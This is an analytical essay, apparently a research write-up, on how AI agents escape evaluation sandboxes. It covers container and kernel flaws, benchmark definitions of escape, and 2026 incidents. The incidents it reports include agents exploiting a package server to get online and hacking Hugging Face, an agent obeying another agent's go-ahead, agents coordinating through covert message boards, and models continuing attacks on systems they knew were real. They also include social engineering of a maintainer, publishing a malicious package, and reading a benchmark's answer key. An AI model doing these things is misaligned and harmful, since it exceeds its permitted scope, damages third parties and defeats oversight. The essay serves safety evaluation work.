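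In the two file substitutions, the always-invoked requirement failed, because runc judged one access safe and then granted a different one. CVE-2025-52881 looks more like a confused deputy, because runc was allowed to write to the kernel's settings but the attacker influenced where the writes went. None of the three requirements describes that failure very well.

Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 of runc fixed the flaws, but their history suggests that a patched sandbox may still be escapable. According to Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025), CVE-2025-52881 existed because the fix for a 2019 flaw was incomplete. Ubuntu's update then caused other problems and had to be corrected on 24 November. Sarai had told vendors about the flaws on 16 October, so for almost three weeks an evaluator who wasn't on the private list could have run a fully updated sandbox with escape routes that vendors already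 knew about.

To use these escapes, an attacker has to influence the container's image (the packaged files it starts from) or how runc attaches files to it. An agent that only gets a shell in a container somebody else configured normally can't influence either, but an agent with permission to build and start containers might be able to.

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit lets containers use the host's graphics processors, so evaluators may need it when they give an agent machine-learning work. In CVE-2025-23359, from February 2025, the toolkit checked something and acted on it later, and an attacker could change it in between. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) records that a specially prepared image could gain access to the host's file system under the toolkit's default configuration. This is another failure of the always-invoked requirement, and the repair again needed a second attempt.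 CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) reported that NVIDIA had patched a flaw of the same type in 2024, and Positive Technologies' *Nvidia · Nvidia Container Toolkit · CVE-2025-23359* describes the 2025 flaw as a way around an earlier patch.

NVIDIA's new fix changed how the toolkit treats certain libraries in the container. Because some programs rely on the old behaviour, NVIDIA added a setting that restores it, with a warning that this removes the protection. If an operator uses the setting and an agent then escapes, the case resembles granted authority, because the operator knowingly accepted a risk. But the operator asked only for a library, so it would be odd to say that the configuration granted access to the host's files. By containerd's test, the escape is still defeated enforcement.

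The toolkit had another serious flaw that July. It runs small programs to prepare each container, and in CVE-2025-23266 an attacker could use some of them to run code with elevated permissions. GCVE (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.0 out of 10. Adding the toolkit to a sandbox also adds it to the trusted computing base, even if the task depends little on the graphics processor.

### Flaws in the kernel

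Control groups cap resource use, but one of their older features can also make the kernel run a program with administrator rights outside the container. In CVE-2022-0492, the kernel failed to check that a process configuring this feature had the necessary privilege. Yuval Avrahami of the security company Palo Alto Networks, quoted by Security Affairs, wrote that the kernel "mistakenly exposed a privileged operation to unprivileged users".

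The always-invoked requirement clearly failed here. The affected versions listed by GCVE (2022) go back to Linux 2.6.24, from 2008, so the omission remained in publicly readable code for about 14 years.

The kernel's developers fixed the flaw by adding the check. Red Hat's *CVE-2022-0492* says that even without the fix, the default SELinux rules blocked the escape on OpenShift, the company's container platform. Old flaws like this stay relevant because many machines go unpatched. In June 2026, more than four years after CVE-2022-0492 was published, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

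Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847) is harder to classify. The kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory. Red Hat's *CVE-2022-0847* explains that a field in a kernel data structure could contain a leftover value, and that an ordinary user could exploit this to write to the in-memory copy of a read-only file.

The kernel correctly gave the process permission only to read the file. The write then went through code for passing data between programs, which treated the memory as writable because of the leftover value. One can call this a failure of the always-invoked requirement, because no check had approved the write. But the cause was an ordinary programming mistake in a part of the kernel that had little to do with access control, which is an argument for blaming the kernel's size instead.

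Classifying Dirty Pipe under size isn't very informative, because almost any kernel bug would fit there. A large kernel explains why such bugs survive but doesn't help much to distinguish them.

Keeping runc on a read-only file system protected it from CVE-2019-5736 in 2019, but Dirty Pipe also undermines this defence because it bypasses the kernel's enforcement of read-only access. A container could use the flaw against its host only if it could read a host file worth changing, so the danger varied between configurations.

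The fix was to initialise the field properly. Red Hat issued its first updates on 10 March 2022, three days after the public disclosure. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2022-002 Dirty Pipe* (2022), Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 contained the underlying flaw, but the known exploits did not work on it. An evaluator who planted the flaw there and used a published exploit to check the task would have found that the exploit failed.

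### The layers of a container system

Researchers usually sort container weaknesses by where they occur. The most extensive scheme is the one by Jarkas, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *A Container Security Survey*. Marchand and colleagues, who use it to organise SandboxEscapeBench, say that it covers more than 200 weaknesses in five layers:

- orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines
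- application, the programs inside the containers
- engine and runtime, including Docker and runc
- host and kernel
- hardware

The survey also groups weaknesses by how an attack works. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Risks and Vulnerabilities in Software Containers* (Sroor, Das and colleagues, 2025) counts 47 categories and 11 routes of attack in the survey, and describes it as highly focused on clouds that many customers share. An agent under test usually can't choose its container's image and settings, as a cloud customer often can, so some of the 200 weaknesses will be out of its reach.

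Classifying weaknesses by layer shows an evaluator which component to inspect or update, but not whether an attacker uses access the container was granted or defeats the controls meant to restrict it. Marchand and colleagues put privileged mode and an exposed Docker socket in the engine and runtime layer alongside the flaws in runc, although only the runc flaws require runc to malfunction. An evaluator needs to know both the layer and whether access was granted or a control was defeated. It also helps to add what an attacker must already have to use the weakness.

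| Case | Layer | Requirement that failed | What the attacker needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode or a shared control socket | Engine and runtime | None | Only the access already granted |
| CVE-2019-5736 | Engine and runtime | Tamperproof | Administrator rights in the container, and somebody to run a command there |
| CVE-2024-21626 | Engine and runtime | Always invoked; tamperproof in some variants | A malicious image, or influence over a new process in the container |
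| runc flaws of November 2025 | Engine and runtime | Always invoked, with one confused deputy | Influence over the image or the attached files |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Engine and runtime | Always invoked | A malicious image and a host with NVIDIA's toolkit |
| CVE-2022-0492 | Host and kernel | Always invoked | A container without SELinux rules or another barrier that blocks the attack |
| Dirty Pipe | Host and kernel | Size, and in effect always invoked | A readable host file worth changing |

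### One flag, very different skills

Three sandboxes can have the same flag in the same file on the host, so agents that escape them submit the same string even though the escapes require different skills. In the first, the operator has shared the Docker socket, and the agent has to notice it and know how to use Docker, which is everyday work for a system administrator. The second has an old version of runc, and the agent has to identify the version, connect it to a known flaw and get an exploit to work under local conditions. The third has a vulnerable kernel, and the agent may have to adapt low-level code to that exact kernel, where a mistake can crash the machine.

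In Marchand and colleagues' first results, models escaped easily through misconfigurations but much less often through the harder runtime and kernel flaws. Claude Mythos Preview later saturated the whole benchmark.

The type of flaw is only a rough guide to how hard an escape is. containerd's developers observe that public exploits become very reliable once a flaw is disclosed. An agent with internet access might download an exploit for a known kernel bug and need less ingenuity than an agent facing an unfamiliar misconfiguration. Finding an unknown flaw in the same kernel would be far harder.

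Severity scores don't establish how difficult an escape was for a particular agent either. Red Hat rated the attack complexity of CVE-2019-5736 as high, while the National Vulnerability Database rated it as low. Both ratings describe the flaw in general, for a human attacker on a typical system. An evaluator needs to establish what the agent had to do in its own sandbox, given the permissions, tools and information it started with.

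## Specifying the boundary and what counts as crossing it

What an agent has to do to escape depends partly on where its evaluator drew the boundary. An agent that reads a secret file on its container's host passes one public benchmark but would fail another that requires it to write a file to the host. Either definition can be reasonable, but the evaluator has to choose one before the run, because afterwards the agent's behaviour could influence her choice.

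### Four things that can come apart

Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to break into a practice server. The specified boundary is the one in her written plan, which puts the agent's container, the practice server and an internal server for software packages inside and everything else outside. The enforced boundary is the limit that her firewall rules, container settings and file permissions impose while the agent runs. The stated conditions are what she tells the agent about its surroundings, for instance that it has no internet access. The scope is what the task permits. Here the agent may attack the practice server but must leave the package server alone, although it can reach both.

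Any two of these can differ:

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Specified and enforced boundary | The plan rules out internet access, but a missing firewall rule leaves it open |
| Specified boundary and stated conditions | The plan allows downloads from the package server, but the evaluator tells the agent it has no network |
| Specified boundary and scope | The program that scores the run is inside the boundary, but the task forbids changing it |
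| Enforced boundary and stated conditions | The evaluator tells the agent it cannot write to a folder, but it can |
| Enforced boundary and scope | The task permits attacks on the practice server only, but the agent can also connect to a colleague's machine |
| Stated conditions and scope | The evaluator tells the agent that every machine it can see is part of the exercise, but the task permits attacks on only one |

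Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* treats hardening a sandbox as a separate job from closing the first of these gaps by verifying that the sandbox "is sealed where intended".

Telling an agent about a limit doesn't enforce it. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, although the configuration gave it to them. In OpenAI's incident the same summer, the environment did not provide direct internet access, but OpenAI (2026) found that its models had exploited an unknown flaw to get online.

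The statement "You have no internet access" describes the agent's environment but doesn't prohibit anything. An agent that finds a working connection learns that the description is wrong, but not whether it may use the connection. To test whether the agent respects a limit, an evaluator has to state the limit as a rule.

An agent can cross a boundary without breaking any rule. In SandboxEscapeBench, the host is outside the boundary but within the scope, since Marchand and colleagues tell the agent it may do anything necessary to complete the challenge, so an agent that escapes has followed its instructions. An agent may also break the rules without leaving its container, for example by editing its own scoring program.

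### What SandboxEscapeBench specifies

SandboxEscapeBench's short threat model specifies the agent's starting access, the boundary under test, the event that counts as crossing it, and the exclusions. A reader needs all four to interpret a result.

The agent starts with a shell in a Linux container, and in most tasks it has administrator rights there. It has the same standard command-line tools in every task. It can connect to the host and to the internet, although it has no search tool. It learns from the prompt that the host is a virtual machine running Ubuntu and where the flag is on that host. A variant of the benchmark also reveals the planted weakness, to separate finding a weakness from using one.

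These details affect what counts as an escape. An agent that downloads a program from a public website does not cross the boundary, because the specification allows internet access. In a test that was supposed to be offline, the same download would show that the boundary had failed.

The boundary under test is the isolation between the container and its host. The agent crosses it by reading a file on the host's file system that lies outside all of the container's namespaces. The namespace condition excludes ordinary reads of the few small files that container software commonly shares with the container from the host's disk, such as the one that records the container's name.

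Marchand and colleagues exclude hypervisor escapes, hardware side channels, and attempts to persuade operators or evaluators. Excluding hypervisor escapes is partly practical, since the virtual machine contains an agent that escapes its container. They also exclude flaws in applications running in a container, because these depend on the application rather than the container's isolation. Every task uses a documented type of weakness with a known working exploit. They exclude unknown flaws because these are "an open-ended, shifting target", whereas a fixed set lets them compare models over time.

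The threat model also includes no monitoring or intrusion detection, and the only time pressure on the agent is a limit on how much text the model may process. A success therefore doesn't show whether the agent could have escaped unnoticed, and the researchers warn against treating their results as the likelihood of a compromise in a defended system.

Exclusions limit what the evaluators can claim, but they don't restrain the agent. The SandboxEscapeBench prompt doesn't mention them, and if an agent obtained the flag through a previously unknown kernel flaw, the harness would still record a success.

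### A suite that counts three kinds of event

Inspect Evals is a public collection of tests for the Inspect framework. It includes *SandboxBench*, which has 15 challenges. Eight test escape, three test exfiltration (sending data out past a network filter) and four test whether the agent can find planted secrets.

To pass an escape challenge in SandboxBench, the agent has to write a particular text into a particular file on the host. A second container, which can read the file's folder, checks whether the text is there. Reading the host's files or pointing out a misconfiguration isn't enough. This requirement separates SandboxBench from SandboxEscapeBench, where one task gives the container a capability that lets it read any file on the host, and reading the flag is a complete success. In SandboxBench, the agent would also have to turn that access into a way to write to the host.

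Requiring the agent to write to the host makes a successful escape more convincing, because an agent that can change the host can usually do more than one that can only read from it. But if the host holds passwords or other people's data, reading may be all an attacker wants, so an evaluator worried about theft should count reading as an escape too.

In the exfiltration challenges, the agent instead starts with the secret and has to get it out, which is closer to Lampson's confinement problem than to an escape. The agent is meant to send the secret to an outside website that echoes it back, and the scorer checks whether the secret appears in the agent's output. But the secret is in the container, so an agent could apparently pass by reading and repeating it without sending it anywhere. If so, a pass doesn't show that the agent got the secret out, which is what the challenge is meant to test.

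Most of the discovery challenges don't involve crossing the boundary. The agent searches for credentials in places such as the container's files and settings, and passes if at least two of the planted secrets appear in its output. Finding credentials is a useful skill for an attacker, but an agent that can do it may still be unable to leave the container.

The suite's published baseline for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, is 11 out of 15, made up of five escapes, three exfiltrations and three discoveries. The separate counts are needed to tell whether a model can escape, because an agent that passed all seven exfiltration and discovery challenges but never escaped would get the same total as one that escaped seven times and failed everything else.

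### How software vendors settle the question in advance

Software companies have to decide what counts as crossing a boundary when someone reports a flaw and expects a fix or a reward. Several publish their definitions to avoid arguing about each report.

Since 2018, Microsoft has published criteria for which Windows flaws it intends to fix. The criteria define a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. They list ten boundaries, each with a goal. For virtual machines, the goal is that an unauthorised guest (the system inside the virtual machine) cannot access or tamper with another guest's code and data. By default, anything not on the list is not a boundary.

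Microsoft also lists things that people commonly mistake for boundaries. Besides Windows containers that share a kernel, these include the separation between an administrator and the main Windows kernel, because Microsoft counts administrators as part of the trusted computing base. By this standard, an agent that starts as administrator of its own virtual machine and takes over that machine's kernel hasn't crossed a boundary yet.

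The rule that only named boundaries count would be useful to an evaluator, because she would have to replace "the sandbox" with something specific, such as the separation between the container and its virtual machine. She should be more cautious about copying the list of exclusions, because it reflects what Microsoft is prepared to fix. An agent that gets from a shared-kernel container to the host has escaped the container, even if the vendor never promised to prevent that.

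kernelCTF is a programme in which Google pays researchers for exploits against the Linux kernel. It names three targets, and a researcher proves success by capturing a flag. But the flag only begins the process. The researcher must also submit the exploit and explain how it works, and Google runs it again to measure how reliable it is. One target has experimental defences, and only exploits that clearly bypass them qualify. If a defence covers one type of memory error and the exploit uses a different type, the researcher is ineligible for that reward despite having the flag. Flaws outside the kernel go to a separate programme.

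These rules make the route part of the definition of success, whereas SandboxEscapeBench's automatic check tests only for the flag. kernelCTF also precisely defines "zero-day", the usual term for an unknown vulnerability. At the time of submission, the main kernel source must contain no patch for the flaw, and nobody may have disclosed it in any form. An evaluator needs a dated test like this before reporting that an agent found a new flaw, because the agent may have remembered a known one.

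A third example is the sandbox in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. It is meant to confine damage from engine bugs to one region of memory. Chromium's *V8 Sandbox* assumes an attacker who can already change any memory inside the sandbox and read memory outside it. A violation is a write that corrupts memory outside the sandbox where no other safeguard applies. The developers list writes that don't count, such as changes to a counter that the program checks again before using it.

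They also provide a test mode that gives testers the assumed powers directly, so testers don't have to find a bug in the engine before testing the sandbox around it. *SandboxEscapeBench* similarly gives the agent a shell, because breaking into the container isn't the skill under test.

A precise attacker model also lets outsiders look for violations. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) presents a tool that simulates an attacker with full control of the sandbox's memory by corrupting the data that trusted code reads from it. Its developers found 19 security bugs in V8 that let an attacker bypass the sandbox.

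V8's automatic test is broader than its definition of a violation. It reports reads outside the sandbox as violations, although the sandbox tries to prevent only writes. The developers explain that reads are hard to filter out and that the same bug may sometimes allow a write. They accept some false alarms and document them, so a tester knows which results need a second look. SandboxBench's exfiltration check appears to accept successes that may not be real, which is a worse error than V8's when the result is a claim about what an agent can do.

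### Partial crossings and crashes

Google runs a similar programme, kvmCTF, for KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) sets out six levels of reward, from $10,000 for a limited read of memory to $250,000 for a full escape from the virtual machine. Dark Reading reported that the rewards aren't cumulative, so a researcher receives only the reward for the attack's end point.

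An evaluator can grade runs by the furthest stage each one reached. This separates an agent that gained partial access to the host but failed to read the flag from one that never found the weakness, whereas a yes-or-no grade gives both the same score. The evaluator has to define the stages beforehand, because almost any failed attempt can look like progress to someone looking for it afterwards.

A crossing can also be partial because the layout has several boundaries. In SandboxEscapeBench, an agent that reaches the virtual machine but not the outer machine has succeeded completely, because the container's isolation is the only boundary under test. If the evaluators had specified the outer machine's boundary instead, the same run would be a failure, and "the agent escaped" would be misleading. It would be clearer to report that the agent crossed from the container to the virtual machine but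 not from there to the outer machine, and that it had permission to use the internet throughout.

Crashes are harder to classify. An agent that attacks the kernel may bring down its container or the whole virtual machine without reading anything. Marchand and colleagues count both as failures, arguing that in real use a crash would attract attention and stop the agent from acting. The first reason fits badly with a threat model that assumes no monitoring. The second is stronger, since an agent that has lost its shell can't get the flag.

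In its severity ratings, Microsoft says that a virtual machine guest that causes a denial of service on the host or in another guest is "effectively defeating the virtualization security boundary". This makes sense for a cloud company because its other customers lose service when the host goes down. By analogy, an agent that crashes the machine hosting its container has crossed a boundary if the specification protects that machine's availability, but crashing only its own container does not count. V8's developers similarly filter out crashes that are harmless to the sandbox.

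The definitions differ even for simple events. In the table, the two benchmarks define a crossing in terms of files on the host, while kvmCTF and V8 define it in terms of memory.

| Event | SandboxEscapeBench | SandboxBench (escape) | kvmCTF | V8 sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading outside the boundary | Success if it yields the flag | Not enough | $10,000 or $50,000 | Not a violation |
| Writing outside the boundary | No credit without the flag | Success if it is the required text | $50,000 or $100,000 | Violation if it corrupts unprotected memory |
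| Causing a crash | Failure | No credit | $20,000 for denial of service | Ignored if harmless |

### Shared services and found passwords

Two agents may run in separate sandboxes that can both reach the same package server. If one leaves a note on the server and the other reads it, neither has reached the host or the internet, and each has contacted only a service it was allowed to use. This counts as a crossing only if someone specified a boundary between the runs.

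In 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to stay isolated exchanged messages through an internal package service that the company had given them access to. OpenAI's technical report lists this separately from a later intrusion, in which OpenAI says agents exploited a flaw to "move beyond their sandbox environment".

I think an evaluator should name other runs as lying outside the boundary.

Microsoft's goal for virtual machines already covers other guests, and Google's *kCTF VRP Setup*, the rules for attacks on its contest infrastructure, lists access to the flags of other challenges as one of two attacks of interest. Separation between runs also affects the statistics. If one run passes its solution to four others, the evaluator counts five successes but has only one independent demonstration of skill.

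Another difficulty is deciding whether logging in with a found password counts as an escape. During the development of SandboxEscapeBench, models twice logged in to the host using the virtual machine software's publicly available default credentials. The host's login service worked correctly in accepting valid credentials, but the models had still met the benchmark's definition of success by reading a file on the host from inside the container. Marchand and colleagues treated both cases as unintended shortcuts and removed the default credentials.

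Microsoft's severity ratings suggest a way to decide such cases. Microsoft assures customers that an ordinary process cannot gain administrator rights unless somebody has provided the credentials "via intentionally authorized methods". By that standard, the answer depends on how the agent got the password and whether the evaluator meant it to have it. If she planted the password in the container as part of the task, using it is the intended route. If she left a published default in place, the agent has crossed the specified boundary, but the barrier was little better than an open path, whereas an agent that worked out a strong password would have defeated a real barrier.

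### Does using a misconfiguration count as an escape?

Security organisations disagree about what counts as an escape. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, covers container escapes in *Escape to Host* (2021), which includes the use of privileged containers and shared control sockets. MITRE D3FEND's *Escape to Host* reproduces a broader version of the entry from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue for AI systems, which gives the example of changing an agent's configuration to disable safety features or user confirmations.

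The broad definition is defensible because the host is exposed, and defenders have to detect the intruder, whether a barrier failed or an operator forgot to put one up. Marchand and colleagues add that their easiest tasks resemble mistakes that occur in developer tools, improvised test harnesses and quickly built prototypes. An agent that can exploit only misconfigurations could still escape many real sandboxes.

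containerd's developers don't count it as a vulnerability when an attacker uses access that the operator granted. The hacking contest Pwn2Own has a similar rule for coding agents. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) excludes vulnerabilities that require "unsafe or permission-less modes". Rashidi interprets the rules as requiring a crossing that is possible in ordinary use, not one that depends on a misconfiguration. If a user has switched off the permission prompts, an agent that acts without asking hasn't bypassed any control.

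Both sides can be right about the same event, because one describes where the intruder ended up and the other describes what failed. For a test of an agent's skill, it matters more whether the evaluator introduced the misconfiguration deliberately.

If she shares the host's control socket with the container as the task's planted weakness, a success shows that the agent can find and use it. Seven of SandboxBench's eight escape challenges work this way. But if the task is to exploit a kernel flaw and somebody forgot to remove the socket, the socket is a confound, like the forgotten shared folder, because the agent may have escaped through it instead of through the kernel flaw.

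An accidental route can be a real vulnerability rather than a misconfiguration. In two SandboxEscapeBench tasks, the researchers chose an old kernel because it had a particular flaw, but models got the flag through a different flaw in the same kernel. Those models defeated a barrier, so they escaped even by the narrow definition, but they did not demonstrate the skill each task was built to test.

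Accidental weaknesses are worth reporting as findings about the sandbox, because agents will meet them outside the laboratory and an evaluator who discounts them will underestimate the danger. Inspect Evals lets users run the SandboxBench challenges against their own configurations, where they are looking for unplanned weaknesses. The suite's open-ended challenge also uses an ordinary container with no planted weakness. Its developers expect agents to fail unless they discover a new technique or a flaw in Docker, so any success would call for an investigation.

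The evaluator can separate the two uses by listing the planted weaknesses before the run and treating every other route as accidental. Google makes a similar distinction in its contests, where players are supposed to break the challenges but not the sandbox around them, because escaping the sandbox would let them solve challenges "in unintended ways". Google therefore names a sandbox breakout as a distinct attack, which players report separately from the challenge.

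## Telling escapes from open paths and out-of-scope actions

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. In most cases, an agent told to attack a practice target attacked somebody's real system, but the agents reached real systems in different ways. OpenAI's broke through a network restriction, Anthropic's used a connection that Anthropic thought was closed, and UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

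### How OpenAI's agents got online

In the ExploitGym benchmark, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a flag. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced both models' safeguards so that the scores would reflect what the models could do.

OpenAI's specification gave the agents no internet access. They still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them connect to Artifactory, JFrog's package service. OpenAI ran Artifactory on its own network, and the service could download packages from the internet. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) called this a highly isolated environment with network access only for installing packages.

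The enforced boundary came close to that description. OpenAI reports that on 9 July an agent gained administrator rights on the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there, but the network controls blocked it. The agent then got online by exploiting what OpenAI says was a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory.

This resembles the earlier example of a package server that fetches whatever an agent asks for, but unlike the policy in that example, OpenAI's did not permit every step. Only days before, the company had limited the kinds of request that agents could make to Artifactory, because agents in an earlier run had taken administrator control of it. The agents in the later run therefore got access that the configuration should have ruled out. This is defeated enforcement by containerd's test, and it counts as an escape even under a narrow definition.

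The agent of 9 July crossed two boundaries, but only one crossing gave it internet access. It moved from a sandbox to the surrounding virtual machine, which is roughly the success criterion in SandboxEscapeBench, and still had no internet connection. Other agents had already reached the internet through Artifactory the day before.

Once online, the agents looked for solutions to their tasks and guessed that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might have some. They used account credentials they found exposed on the internet, along with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run code on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories. By then they were defeating Hugging Face's barriers instead of OpenAI's.

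The agents were also acting outside the scope of the task, and at least one had noticed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent reasoning that its instructions were to exploit the target, "not external HF". The agent paused, but another agent then posted a message telling it to go, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation.

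In a smaller intrusion, one agent took control of a customer's container at Modal, a cloud computing company, by exploiting an application that the customer had put online without a login. Modal confirmed that its own platform and isolation were not compromised, so the agent did not escape from the container into Modal's systems.

### A message board that needed no exploit

The agents had been leaving one another notes since May. In a training run that month, one agent needed a file it could not get, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and began to leave their own. They could do this because the shared credentials OpenAI had issued for installing packages also let them write files. OpenAI says the agents did not exploit a vulnerability to leave the notes.

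OpenAI meant agents in most of its tests to stay isolated from one another, so the notes crossed a specified boundary, but by an open path. In early July the company withdrew the shared credentials from new runs and rebuilt Artifactory, which erased the notes. But the rebuilt service let agents create folders without logging in, so they soon had a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used it between 7 and 13 July.

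JFrog could patch the flaw in Artifactory, but only OpenAI could take away the write access it had given the agents. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from this environment.

Agents didn't always need to find a new flaw to escape. Some could follow directions that others had posted on the message board. In another real escape, on 19 July, agents got from an Artifactory container to its host machine through a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel, using an existing exploit that they downloaded and adapted.

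The agents looked elsewhere partly because some tasks were impossible. As early as 8 May, OpenAI had given an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents but had blocked its internet access. The agent tried to get online through Artifactory and failed. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198.

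A task that no model has solved may still have a solution, although ExploitGym warned that some of its tasks might not. Impossible tasks also cannot explain everything the agents did. According to OpenAI, most agents already had the correct flag, worked out from code published online. Some had read that the benchmark also checks how an agent obtained the flag, and they kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not include that check, so the extra intrusion gained them nothing.

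Other agents found the same message board and refused to take part. One wrote "We won't" and called breaking into Hugging Face's servers clearly unethical.

### The connection Anthropic did not know about

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these runs, which made up three incidents, a Claude model reached the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems.

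All six runs used capture-the-flag exercises from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Anthropic's specification ruled out internet access, but the machines had a live connection. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the connection. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

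Three models took part, and they responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs. The exercise's fictional company had the same name as a real website, and when the model had trouble reaching the simulated company it attacked the real one. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
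- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python, in the hope that the fictional company would install it. Fifteen real systems did, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. Early in the run it had reasoned that publishing the package would not be acceptable on the real internet, but it then talked itself into believing that the internet it saw was simulated.
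- An internal research model could not reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it concluded that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic said that OpenAI's models had exploited a new vulnerability to escape isolation, whereas Claude had reached the internet "via an open path" and then used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords. Anthropic concluded that its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in what the model was disposed to do).

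The first half of that contrast holds up well, although "open path" fits the Mythos 5 run a little less neatly than the others. In a later and longer assessment, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 reached the real internet with credentials it had found inside the exercise. An exercise of this kind invites the agent to collect credentials, so the model was acting as intended, and the connection worked normally in accepting them because they were valid. Still, the model had to find the credentials and try them, which is slightly more than an agent does when it starts with a working connection.

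The later assessment also corrects the count to seven runs in four incidents. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of runs with internet access, which included the fourth incident. In that incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe.

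### One faulty environment, several developers

Irregular was also testing other companies' models. On 4 August OpenAI disclosed that its models had gone online during one of Irregular's exercises, again after a prompt that ruled out internet access. One model exploited a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI said the model mistook the website for part of the exercise and that the case involved no sophisticated sandbox escape.

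Meta made a similar disclosure the next day. According to CTV News, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model unintended internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites an unnamed person who said it had changed the other company's internal systems. According to IBM, Irregular said this case involved no sandbox escape either.

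Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the later disclosures to the same problem as Anthropic's shared-name case. Irregular had invented a company for one scenario and checked that the name was free, but missed a little-known real domain. Models from different developers then attacked that domain in a small fraction of runs. This scenario should therefore count as one containment failure, even though three companies made announcements. The runs should still be counted separately when tallying what models did.

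Irregular reports that the instructions in this scenario included the internal addresses of the agents' simulated target. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that none of its prompts specified which systems were in scope, since giving a target's address doesn't forbid access to other systems. But the addresses gave the agents some reason to doubt that a website at a different address belonged to the company they were looking for, which makes their mistake harder to excuse.

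### Internet access by design

UK AISI's agents could reach the open internet without finding a gap in the sandbox, because the institute had deliberately given them access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reviews 122 runs in which the institute tested seven models on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems.

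In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The enforced boundary matched the specified one throughout. UK AISI says the agents did not escape the sandbox, try to break out of it or attack the institute's systems. They did exceed the scope, which covered only the simulated networks.

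It is less certain how clearly the agents had been told this. OpenAI, whose model took two of the 19 actions, says the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. The prompt did not explain how they could use the internet. UK AISI acknowledges that nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or help). Such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

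An agent could reasonably wonder whether it was allowed to open an account on a public website to get a tool. But permission to download tools is much harder to read as permission to deceive a stranger into approving malicious code. Most of the 19 actions probably count as "out of scope" whatever one thinks of the prompt, though a few of the milder ones are debatable.

UK AISI had also misconfigured some of the prompts, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the range without leaving the intended scope. The faulty prompts could explain much of the out-of-scope behavior, since OpenAI's agents also strayed most on tasks they could not solve, but UK AISI concludes that they don't explain all of it, because agents in some runs behaved the same way with all the instructions they needed.

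Mythos 5 took 17 actions over 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions in one of its 35 runs. These figures don't give a reliable rate for either model, because most of the activity came from a single agent's sustained effort and the runs were not independent. That agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

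UK AISI's agents communicated across runs, as the agents at OpenAI had, but through a public website instead of an internal service. UK AISI describes its agents as independent, but they had access to the whole internet, and nothing in the setup stopped them from communicating.

### An answer key on GitHub

The mildest of these cases involved Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Frontier Security, the firm that tested the model, disclosed the case. Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* quotes Frontier's report, which says that the sandbox blocked most websites but left GitHub reachable. The model found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's public files and read the solution.

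eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that Frontier said it had not meant to enable internet access. Frontier had built the test on Inspect. UK AISI called Frontier's account "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users are responsible for configuring the software. The two disagree about who left the gap, but both accounts are consistent with an open path, which the model used as a shortcut to the answer without attacking anyone.

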